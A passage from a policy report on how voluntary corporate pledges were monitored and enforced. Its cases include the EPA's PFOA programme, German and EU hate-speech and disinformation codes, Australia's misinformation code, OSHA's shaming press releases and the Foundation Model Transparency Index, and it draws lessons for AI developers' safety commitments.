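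Numerical targets alone cannot explain this, because 33/50 also had them and almost a quarter of its measurable pledges failed. But EPA gave all eight PFOA producers the same demanding target, instead of letting each choose its own, and required a progress report from each company every year. With only eight reports to read, EPA could follow up with a company that fell behind, which would have been much harder with 1,300. The small number also made free riding difficult, since a company that broke its promise would be easy to notice.

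Companies did not have to include PFOA in the Toxics Release Inventory until 2020, so outsiders could not check the companies' reported figures against a public register. The best independent evidence comes from blood tests by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which show that Americans' average PFOA levels fell by more than 70% between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. That supports the companies' claims, although the decline began before the programme did.

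Litigation probably mattered more than the reports. People living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued the company in 2001 over PFOA in their drinking water, and DuPont agreed to a settlement worth more than $100 million before the programme started. In December 2005, a month before the invitation, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's allegations that it had withheld information about the chemical's risks. Any company that kept using PFOA could expect more lawsuits, whether or not it joined the programme. The threat of a ban was fairly weak, because the chemicals law of the time made it very hard for EPA to ban anything. A court had overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991.

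Companies could afford to keep the promise because they had substitutes. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, so some of the cut from the 2000 baseline was under way before any company signed. Other companies developed related chemicals that could do the same job, so they could keep selling most of their products. In the earlier inequality, the cost of keeping the pledge, K, was fairly low, and the legal risk of continuing with PFOA was high.

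No one can say exactly how much each of these factors contributed. All eight companies joined, so researchers cannot compare them with similar companies outside the programme, as they did for Responsible Care and 33/50. The most likely explanation is that lawsuits and substitutes made the companies willing to give up PFOA, while the common target and annual reports gave them a deadline and made it awkward to fall behind.

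The leading AI developers are also few enough for a government to track individually, and some face serious lawsuits. But they have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. Nobody has a measure of AI risk as simple as pounds of a chemical either, so a pledge to reduce dangerous behaviour by 95% would mean little without an agreed test.

Even a precise target can leave the underlying problem unsolved. DuPont replaced PFOA in some of its manufacturing with GenX, a chemical that also persists in the environment. In 2017, people in and around Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX from a plant upstream had reached their drinking water. The plant's owner, a company DuPont had spun off, could release GenX without breaking the PFOA pledge.

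## What happened to internet platforms' agreements with governments?

EPA could compare some chemical companies' pledges with a public register of emissions. No such register exists for illegal or misleading posts, so governments that asked internet platforms to deal with them needed another way to check the results. In Germany, and under an EU code on hate speech, outsiders reported posts and counted how many the platforms removed. Under an EU code on disinformation and a similar one in Australia, governments relied mainly on the platforms' own reports. The counts showed fairly quickly which companies were falling short, but regulators and researchers who relied on company reports spent years asking for usable data.

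### Germany's 24-hour promise

In September 2015, during a surge of racist posts about refugees, Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, agreed with Facebook to set up a task force on illegal hate speech. Google (for YouTube), Twitter and several civil-society groups joined. The task force published *Together against Hate Speech* (2015) that December. In it, the companies said they would aim to review most reported content in less than 24 hours and remove it "if necessary". They gave themselves until mid-2016 to put this into practice.

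Maas described a stronger promise than the written text contained. According to AFP's *Germany says internet giants to crack down on hate speech* (2015), he said that the companies had committed to removing illegal content within 24 hours. Under that text, a company could review a post within an hour, wrongly decide that it was legal, leave it up and still keep its promise.

The youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net, a member of the task force, tested the companies with funding from two federal ministries. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017) describes the method. In January and February 2017, staff searched by hand for posts that broke German criminal law, such as Holocaust denial, and chose 180 on each platform. They reported these from ordinary accounts that the companies could not trace to jugendschutz.net, and checked after 24 hours,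 48 hours and a week whether they had been removed. They reported any remaining posts again through the platform's channel for trusted organisations, if it had one, and finally by email to a contact at the company.

| Share of illegal posts removed | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary user's report, summer 2016 | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| After an ordinary user's report, early 2017 | 39% | 90% | 1% |
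| Within 24 hours of that report, early 2017 | 33% | 82% | 0% |
| By the end of the test, early 2017 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Only YouTube was keeping the agreement, as jugendschutz.net understood it. The last row shows that Facebook and Twitter removed nearly everything once a government-backed organisation emailed them, which makes it hard for them to argue that they had only disagreed about the law.

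After the summer test, jugendschutz.net showed the companies their results and suggested improvements, and in November 2016 Maas threatened them with legislation. YouTube added a form for reporting breaches of German law and improved greatly. Facebook and Twitter improved mainly in how fast they answered emails from jugendschutz.net. Twitter removed 80% of the illegal posts reported in those emails within 24 hours, up from 3% in the previous test. The anonymous accounts were essential because a company that can recognise the tester can improve its score without handling other users' reports any better.

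Although Maas had asked for the pledge himself, he publicised its failure, probably because it helped him make the case for a law.

### The Network Enforcement Act

Maas's ministry drafted the Network Enforcement Act within weeks of the second test, and parliament passed it that summer. The act gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts after a complaint and generally seven days to remove other illegal posts. They also had to publish regular reports on complaints. The draft allowed fines of up to €5 million for the employee responsible and €50 million for the company, according to the German broadcaster DW. The fines were for failing to run a proper complaints system, not normally for a single wrong decision.

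The two best-known fines were much smaller than the maximum, and neither was for leaving illegal posts online. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting the complaints it received. Digiday reported that Facebook counted 1,704 complaints for the first half of 2018, while Twitter counted 264,000 and YouTube 215,000. Facebook had put its form for complaints under the Act where few users found it, and it left out complaints made through its normal reporting button. In 2022 the office fined the messaging service Telegram about €5.1 million because it had no proper complaints channel and no legal contact in Germany.

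Critics said the Act would encourage companies to delete lawful posts, because it punished them only for removing too little. Suppose that leaving up an illegal post costs a company an average of €1,000 in fines and bad publicity, while deleting a lawful one costs it €50 in dealing with an annoyed user. If a moderator thinks a post has a 10% chance of being illegal, leaving it up has an expected cost of €100 and deleting it an expected cost of €45, so the company will delete the post even though it is probably lawful.

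It is unclear how often this happened. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed or blocked 11% of the content users complained about and YouTube 27%, so neither company was deleting everything. But the rates may be low only because users complained about a lot of harmless posts, and they don't show whether the removed posts were illegal. An article by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded that "the bare numbers don't tell much". In 2021 parliament amended the Act so that users could ask a company to reconsider a removal.

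Companies could still remove too little. In February 2020 the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, reported videos that it considered clearly illegal and found that YouTube blocked or deleted only 35% of them. The group tested YouTube with different material than jugendschutz.net had used, so the result doesn't prove that YouTube had got worse since 2017. But YouTube treated identical videos differently, which suggests that the threat of a large fine had not made its moderators consistent.

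### The EU's code on hate speech

In May 2016 the European Commission agreed a similar code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content if necessary. Other platforms joined later, including TikTok in 2020.

The Commission organised regular tests. In the 2022 round, which it describes in *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), 33 civil-society groups and three public bodies sent the companies 3,634 notices over about six weeks, reporting only content they considered illegal under their national laws. They sent 2,765 notices through channels open to everyone and 869 through channels for trusted organisations, then recorded how quickly each company reacted, whether it removed the content and whether it replied.

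| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

Der Standard's *EU Commission* (2017) reported that the removal rate had more than doubled between the first two rounds. Germany was preparing its Act at the time, and regular tests made it easy to see which companies lagged, but it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

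The later decline fits the earlier inequality, in which companies have less reason to keep a pledge once a law is coming anyway. The Commission proposed a binding law for platforms, the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, and rates fell in the next round. But this explanation doesn't fit YouTube, which removed 58.8% of the reported content in 2021 and 90.4% in 2022.

The decline did not put the companies in breach, because they had promised to review most notices within a day and still reviewed 64.4% of them in that time. The code set no target for removals, although the removal rate got much of the attention.

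There are other reasons to be careful with the removal rate:

- **Nobody ruled on the notices.** Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of those it received in 2022 and Instagram with 16.4%. If the companies were right about some of these, a 100% removal rate would have meant deleting lawful speech.
- **The sample was not representative.** It depended on which groups took part and what they chose to report, as the Commission acknowledged.
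- **Trusted organisations got better treatment.** Companies removed content more often when a notice came through a trusted channel, by a margin of 25.4 percentage points. With that year's mix of notices, this implies removal rates of roughly 83% for trusted organisations and 58% for everyone else.
- **It did not measure exposure.** A company could remove most reported posts while many more stayed up because nobody in the exercise had reported them.

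Neither the German nor the EU test measured wrongful removals. A company that deleted everything reported to it would have scored 100% on both. The testers could have detected such removals by also reporting some offensive but lawful posts.

The Commission had planned to add LinkedIn to a 2023 round, but its page on *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists no round after 2022. In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act. Companies now promise to review at least two-thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. This threshold is more exact than "the majority", but the promise covers only notices from senders the companies can recognise.

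### The EU's code on disinformation

Promises about disinformation are harder to test this way because most disinformation is legal. The EU's disinformation code, which began in 2018, mainly asks companies to work with fact-checkers, label political advertisements, give researchers data and take other such steps rather than delete posts. Outsiders can see little of this work, so the code relied on companies to report on themselves.

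The Commission found shortcomings in the first version and published guidance on fixing them. In June 2022, 34 signatories presented a stronger code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each company chose which measures to adopt. The largest platforms then had to report every six months, with written answers and figures for individual countries.

The new reports were more detailed but still poor. *But did they really?*, a study of the first reports, published in early 2023, found that the platforms had only partly complied with the code. According to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*, 55% of the written answers were missing or incomplete. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, was the only major platform that failed to send a complete report. It left the code in May 2023, as Time's *Twitter Withdraws From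 EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says* reported. Under the code, a company could leave just by notifying the other signatories' task force.

Companies that stayed did not necessarily keep their promises. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, assessed Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024 and found a gap between what they had committed to and what could be verified (Desmarais, 2025, *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says*).

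*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the companies' reports on fact-checking with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. Meta reported partnerships with 29 fact-checking organisations without naming them or saying where they were based. Fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. They rated Meta and Google as good or fair overall and TikTok as poor, though only four of them had an agreement with TikTok.

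### What recognition under the Digital Services Act changed

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July. The code remained voluntary but gained some legal weight. Independent auditors must now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have chosen. If an auditor finds a problem, the company has a month to report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not followed them. According to the Commission, full adherence may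 also count as a suitable way to reduce risks under the Act. If a company refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may count the refusal against it when deciding whether it has broken the Act.

Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calls the recognised code "legally binding", but also says that a platform can reject any of its measures if it shows that its alternative works at least as well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly voluntary.

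The companies prepared for the audits by promising less. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that had also signed the code, compared what eleven services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had signed up to in 2022 and in January 2025. The average number of measures per service fell from about 77 to 53, a drop of 31%. The largest cuts were to measures on support for fact-checkers (64%), political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%).

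Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn dropped every fact-checking measure. LinkedIn said these measures were out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated the risk from election misinformation as "high" in its own risk assessment. TikTok kept some on the condition that similar services did the same. Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all of theirs, but Meta said it would keep reviewing whether they still applied.

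Some cuts were reasonable. Google's advertising service, LinkedIn and TikTok said they did not accept political advertisements, so they had less need for measures on labelling them. All the companies also dropped a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted data, but the Act had already given national regulators a similar job. But LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping several measures to help users, including one on media literacy. A company cannot fail an audit on a promise it has withdrawn, so the prospect of audits gave companies a reason to drop any promise on which they might fail.

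This may have been worth accepting in exchange for better checking, but it is too early to tell. The first reports since recognition cover the second half of 2025, and the studies that found weak compliance mostly used earlier reports.

### Whether anyone has paid for breaking the disinformation code

No fine up to early December 2026 appears to be based on the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching duties in the Act, which it could not opt out of. The Commission found that X's blue ticks misled users about whose accounts it had verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The code also covers advertising and researchers' access, but X had left it two and a half years earlier.

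The same is true of later cases. The online marketplace Temu received a €200 million fine for breaching the Act over illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of breaching the Act's duties to assess and reduce risks by failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

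The code could still matter as evidence that a platform had breached the Act. If a platform dropped a measure that its competitors used and could not show that it had replaced it, the Commission would find it easier to argue that the platform had not taken reasonable steps.

A promise can have more force if a company makes it to settle an investigation. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The Act lets the Commission make such commitments binding and fine a company that breaks them.

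### What expulsion cost X in Australia

In December 2019 the Australian government asked the industry to write a code on misinformation. The trade association DIGI published one in February 2021. Signatories report on themselves once a year, and a regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), reviews the reports but cannot demand data.

In September 2023, a few weeks before a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body called the Voice, X removed the tool that let users report political misinformation. The campaign group Reset Australia complained to DIGI. A committee independent of the signatories handled the case, and North Coast Voices' *Confirmation that X Corp (formerly Twitter Inc) closed and left closed* (2023) reprints its decision. DIGI and researchers at RMIT University confirmed that the tool was gone. X's representative withdrew from the hearing less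 than two hours before it began, and X never sent the documents it had promised. On 27 November the committee removed X from the list of signatories, saying X could no longer remedy the breach.

Brookes noted in *Musk shtick* that this was the toughest penalty available, but it seems to have had almost no effect on X. X paid no fine and no longer had to publish an annual report. UTS (2023), the university whose Centre for Media Transition helped DIGI write the code, compared the decision to "expelling a student for truancy". The decision harmed X's reputation, but X's managers showed little sign of caring. UTS (2024) pointed out that once X was out of the code, no rules on misinformation applied to it in Australia.

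Australia's online safety regulator had stronger powers, and in the same period it fined X more than A$600,000 for failing to answer questions about child sexual abuse material. X refused to pay and went to court, but it could not end its legal duty to answer by leaving a voluntary scheme.

Expulsion can work when members value what they would lose. A company removed from Safe Harbor lost a legal way to receive European data. DIGI's signatories gained only a good reputation and perhaps some protection from regulation, and X could benefit from any delay in legislation without being a member.

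The code was little more effective with companies that stayed. Reset Australia also complained about Meta's reporting, but the committee dismissed the complaint. Its rules let it find a breach only if information in a company's report is "materially false", according to InnovationAus, so a vague report is safer than a precise one. ACMA had been asking for better reporting since 2020. In *Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), it said that the companies' data was patchy and that they had made no discernible progress on choosing performance indicators.

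ACMA had also been asking for legal powers since 2021. The government introduced a bill but dropped it in November 2024 for lack of Senate support. ACMA (2025) later reported that platforms had acted on fewer pieces of content and that support for fact-checking appeared to be stalling. Most of this change probably came before the bill was dropped, because the companies' reports covered 2024. DIGI's 2025 proposal to narrow the code's scope came afterwards, so it is better evidence that platforms commit to less once the threat of a law is gone.

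### Who measured, how often and under what threat

| Agreement | Who measured | How often | Threat behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German task force | A state-funded organisation sending test reports | Two main tests, six months apart | A national law | One company of three kept the promise, and parliament passed the law |
| EU hate-speech code | Mostly civil-society groups sending notices | Seven rounds in six years | National laws, then an EU law | Removals rose from 28% to about 71%, then fell |
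| EU disinformation code | The companies, with researchers checking their reports | Every six months from 2023 for the largest platforms | The Digital Services Act | Reports were incomplete, X left and others cut their commitments |
| Australian code | The companies, with a regulator reviewing their reports | Once a year | A bill that failed in 2024 | Data stayed patchy and X lost its status |

How compliance was measured seems to have mattered more than how often. The largest platforms reported on disinformation every six months, but researchers still could not tell whether they were keeping their promises. Two tests were enough to show that Twitter was ignoring ordinary users in Germany. Four cases cannot prove the point, however, especially since the two agreements that outsiders tested also concerned posts that were already illegal, which companies may find it easier to agree to remove.

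Outsiders could use the German method to check whether developers keep some AI promises. For example, they could send a public chatbot dangerous requests from ordinary accounts and count how many it refused. They could not use the method to find out whether the developer had tested the model before release.

A credible threat also helped, though it did not guarantee results. Maas carried out his threat, but Facebook's response to ordinary users had worsened while he was making it. The threat in Australia was weaker because the government did not have the votes it needed.

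### The free-speech objection

Some critics think governments should not make these agreements at all. In a democracy, a government that wants to ban speech normally has to pass a law, which courts can strike down. If officials persuade a platform to delete posts, they may get the same result without a vote or court review. Users whose posts are deleted may never learn that the government was involved. The platform can say it was only applying its own rules, and constitutional protections for speech generally restrict governments rather than companies.

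A threat strong enough to make a company keep its promise may also make the promise involuntary, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants pledges to work. Such pressure can also affect lawful speech. Under the German agreement, companies were to check reports against their own rules as well as German law, so a government-sponsored process could lead them to remove a legal post. The disinformation code goes further, since its signatories acknowledge that they are limiting the spread of ["otherwise lawful content"](The Code).

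American courts have long recognised the danger of officials pressuring companies to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors stopped selling the ones it listed. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

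Proving coercion is difficult, though. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown a strong enough link between the officials' requests and the harm the plaintiffs feared. Two months later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire, and that this pressure was wrong. Users who cannot find out why a post was removed can hardly challenge the government's role in its removal.

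Governments have a good reply where the speech is already illegal. AP's *Germany* (2015) reported Maas as saying that the 2015 agreement was meant to apply German law online, not to curtail free speech. A government that asks a company to obey an existing criminal law is not creating a new ban. Officials may also criticise companies and try to persuade them, and American courts object only when persuasion becomes coercion. But this reply assumes companies can reliably recognise illegal posts, and it does little to justify pressure over lawful misinformation.

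Governments can avoid much of the problem by asking for better procedures instead of fewer posts. The Australian committee removed X because users had no way to report misinformation, without judging any post. Binding law can also protect users better than an informal agreement. Unlike the German task force, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain most removals and lets users appeal. A law can still encourage companies to delete too much, as critics said of the Network Enforcement Act, but at least courts and voters can see what the government has demanded.

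The objection is weaker against most AI pledges, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities or protecting it from theft does not silence anyone. It applies more directly to promises about what people may publish with AI, such as the accord on deceptive election content that X and other companies signed in Munich in February 2024.

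## Does naming and shaming change what companies do?

The Australian committee could penalise X only through publicity, which achieved almost nothing. But in a well-studied American programme, a single press release about a dangerous workplace led other employers nearby to make theirs safer. The two cases differ mainly in who heard the news and what they could do about it. A broken AI pledge is more like the Australian case, although some AI developers have disclosed more after researchers publicly scored them.

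### What publicity has to achieve

Bad publicity does a company little harm by itself. For it to change what the company does, someone first has to find the breach. An audience then has to hear about it and believe it. That audience must be able to do something the company dislikes, such as buying elsewhere, selling shares, resigning or opening an investigation. Finally, the company must expect the same reaction next time, or it can wait for the story to pass. If each of these four conditions holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only 24% of the time.

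The hardest part of shaming a company over an AI pledge is often finding the breach. *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of 'Shaming' as a Strategy*, which discusses companies' voluntary climate commitments, argues that naming works only if the accuser is credible and has reliable information. A vague pledge makes the accuser's job harder, because the company can reply that it kept the promise as it understood it.

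Many people who hear about a breach can do little about it. Few users would give up a chatbot over a broken safety pledge. Investors can sell their shares, but they have little reason to unless they expect the breach to reduce profits. Skilled staff may have the most power because they are hard to replace, though many own shares in their employer and would lose money in a scandal.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

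*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) provides the strongest causal evidence. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to try to stay just below it.

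A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the local paper because its fine was above the threshold for a press release. Johnson, an economist at Duke University, compared what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. Any sudden difference at the threshold was probably due to the press releases.

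Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), an earlier draft, shows the calculation. A fine above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because the offices did not follow the rule strictly. Later inspections of workplaces within 5 kilometres found an average of 0.45 fewer violations. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26), a 73% cut from the average of 2.36 without a press release.

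Several checks support the result. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds, and none on neighbouring workplaces in other industries. The improvement lasted at least three years. Inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital also fell by almost half, so employers probably did more than correct their paperwork.

The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50 (Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety*, 2020). Johnson used the 50-kilometre area to estimate that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. OSHA typically carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within that area in the three years after a press release (Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). A press release cut violations at these inspections by about 30%, while an inspection cuts later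 violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. These rounded figures make one press release equivalent to 311 × 30 ÷ 48, or about 194, inspections.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the figure at "at least 40" inspections. Both versions also compare a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces with an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace alone, although an inspection that ends in a fine may affect the neighbours too. But even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release. OSHA could not have replaced inspections with press releases, however, because each release reported an inspection's findings.

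Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect injury rates to credit a press release with changing them. Johnson's design largely accounts for this, since those things should affect workplaces on both sides of the threshold equally. Foulke's other criticism is harder to answer. An employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine got no press release, even if it had worse problems than one with a single large fine.

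The study's evidence is stronger for employers who read the news than for those named in it. The named workplaces also seem to have improved, but Johnson had data on so few of them that he called this result only suggestive.

Publicity also worked only where workers had some power. In areas with above-average union membership, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces, whether or not those workplaces were unionized. Where unions were weak, press releases had no detectable effect. Johnson concluded that employers feared workers would use the bad news to demand better conditions. Johnson's 2022 slides, *Regulation by Shaming*, add that the effect was larger in places with strong local newspapers.

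Employers may instead have taken the press releases as a warning that OSHA was cracking down. Johnson tested whether employers were using the releases to learn OSHA's priorities. If so, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the press release described, but other violations fell at least as much. This result doesn't rule out a more general fear of inspectors. The first Trump administration later ended the policy.

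### Stock markets and the emissions register

Investors can also punish bad news. When the US government published the first figures from its register of toxic emissions in June 1989, the share prices of the companies in it fell more than overall market movements would explain. James Hamilton estimated in 1995 that the average company lost $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

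In 1998, Madhu Khanna, Wilma Quimio and Dora Bojilova reported a less encouraging result from their study of chemical companies' share prices after later releases of the figures, from 1990 to 1994. Larger losses in share value led companies to release less pollution on site but send more waste elsewhere, so the total amount of toxic waste hardly changed. An AI developer under similar pressure might improve its score on a published safety test without making its models much safer.

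### How far this applies to pledges

OSHA's inspectors could legally enter workplaces, and the law defined what counted as a violation. Companies were legally required to report their emissions. In both cases the public received facts from an official source. An employer reading about a neighbour's fine also knew that it could be fined for the same violation.

Someone who accuses an AI developer of breaking a pledge usually has none of these advantages. The accuser has to find out what happened, show that it violated the pledge, and persuade people who may never have heard of the pledge. Rivals that read about the breach know they can't be fined for breaking the same promise. Publicity about broken AI pledges will therefore probably have a much smaller effect than OSHA's press releases did. Johnson's finding about unions is more likely to apply to AI pledges, because it concerns the audience's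 power and doesn't depend on a company having broken the law.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The closest evidence on AI comes from a project led by Stanford University researchers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers of foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as chatbots, on how much they disclosed. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. Two researchers score each item separately, and the company can dispute the results before publication.

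| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies sent in reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies sent in reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

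Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies answering the researchers' questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted submitted reports. These could include previously unpublished facts, and on average each company disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 items. The index therefore caused companies to reveal more, but some of the new points were easy to earn. Several companies, for example, gained points by stating that they had not used human labour to create training data.

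The companies with low scores in 2023 improved the most. Among the six companies in all three editions, Amazon rose from 12 to 41 in 2024 and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 75. OpenAI, which had scored near the top, gained one point. This pattern is only weak evidence that shaming works, because the low scorers also had the most to gain from the new method.

The fall in 2025 came mostly from a change in which companies the researchers scored. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported a drop of about 17 points in the average score. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points came from replacing five companies that had averaged a little over 60 in 2024 with four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

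Even the 6-point average fall is hard to interpret. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. The French developer Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped submitting reports and the researchers switched from scoring an open model to a closed one. The other eight companies fell by only about 2 points on average.

Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. But IBM and the business software company Writer became more open, gaining 31 and 16 points.

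The three highest-scoring companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. This resembles the finding about unions, since a business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

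Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues think large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, the index can discourage the worst secrecy among companies that care about their ranking, but it gives them little reason to do better than their rivals. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points, did not submit a report and seem to care little about their ranking.

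Most items on the index are unrelated to promises made to governments, but one concerns a promise several companies made to the Biden administration to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a study that found 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and the researchers say their questions prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different groups of companies, and describing security measures is much easier than stopping a determined thief. Still, this is a rare case in which public scoring seems to have changed what AI companies did about a pledge.

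### Could publicity lead companies to promise less?

A company that has been shamed for breaking a promise may make fewer promises. Suppose a company gains 15 million dollars in goodwill by signing a pledge, would spend 20 million to keep it, and would lose 25 million if caught breaking it. If half of all breaches come to light, breaking the pledge has an expected cost of 12.5 million, so the company signs and breaks it. If 90% come to light, the expected cost rises to 22.5 million. Keeping or breaking the pledge would then cost more than the goodwill is worth, so the company doesn't sign.

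The public loses very little in this example, because the company was never going to keep the promise. A second company that gains 22 million in goodwill will sign in either case, but it keeps its promise only when 90% of breaches become public. Publicity does more harm when it discourages a company from making an ambitious promise that it meant to keep but wasn't sure it could.

The best evidence that companies promise less comes from the EU's disinformation code, where the largest platforms cut their commitments before audits began. They were responding to closer checking that could have legal consequences, so the cuts don't show the effect of publicity alone. Companies may also keep a goal but stop talking about it. In a 2022 survey by the climate consultancy South Pole, almost a quarter of companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Some of those companies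 may be doing everything needed to meet their targets, but outsiders can't hold them to it.

The evidence that publicity makes companies disclose less is weaker. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Fear of a low score may have contributed, but the companies that declined gave other reasons, and one said its team was too busy. Companies that took part also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Google, for instance, said that disclosing its computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have an obvious reason not to describe their training data, whatever score they get.

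It is even harder to show that shaming makes companies leave a pledge. Twitter left the disinformation code about three months after researchers and officials criticised its incomplete report. But Elon Musk had already cut many of the staff who did this work and was hostile to content moderation, so Twitter might well have left anyway.

Companies that never sign avoid some of the blame, because nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise they did not make. A similar problem affected the transparency index. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined in 2025 and so received no score, while Meta cooperated and got a poor one. The researchers partly solved this by scoring six important developers that had submitted nothing. People who monitor pledges could likewise publish a list of companies that refused to sign, or check whether those companies meet the pledge's terms anyway.

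The usual reply to worries about companies weakening their promises is that the public can see the changes. Deleting a promise to test models is harder to hide than failing to test a model, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, as Democracy Reporting International did for the disinformation code. A company that weakens a pledge therefore risks some of the same bad publicity as one that breaks it.

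This reply works only if someone makes the comparison and an audience cares about the result. Few newspapers will run a story about a company revising a policy, which is duller than one about a company breaking a promise. The comparison is also impossible if companies weaken a pledge in private before they sign it. The European Commission reduced this problem by publishing three drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI before the final version, which let outsiders see which measures had become weaker.

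## How do trackers judge whether an AI pledge was kept?

A few university researchers and non-profit groups do most of the slow work of checking AI companies' pledges against their records. Some of their trackers record whether a company published a document, others score what it disclosed, and others collect expert ratings of how responsibly it behaved. These researchers and groups can't see much of what happens inside a company, so a low score seldom proves that the company broke a promise.

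### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

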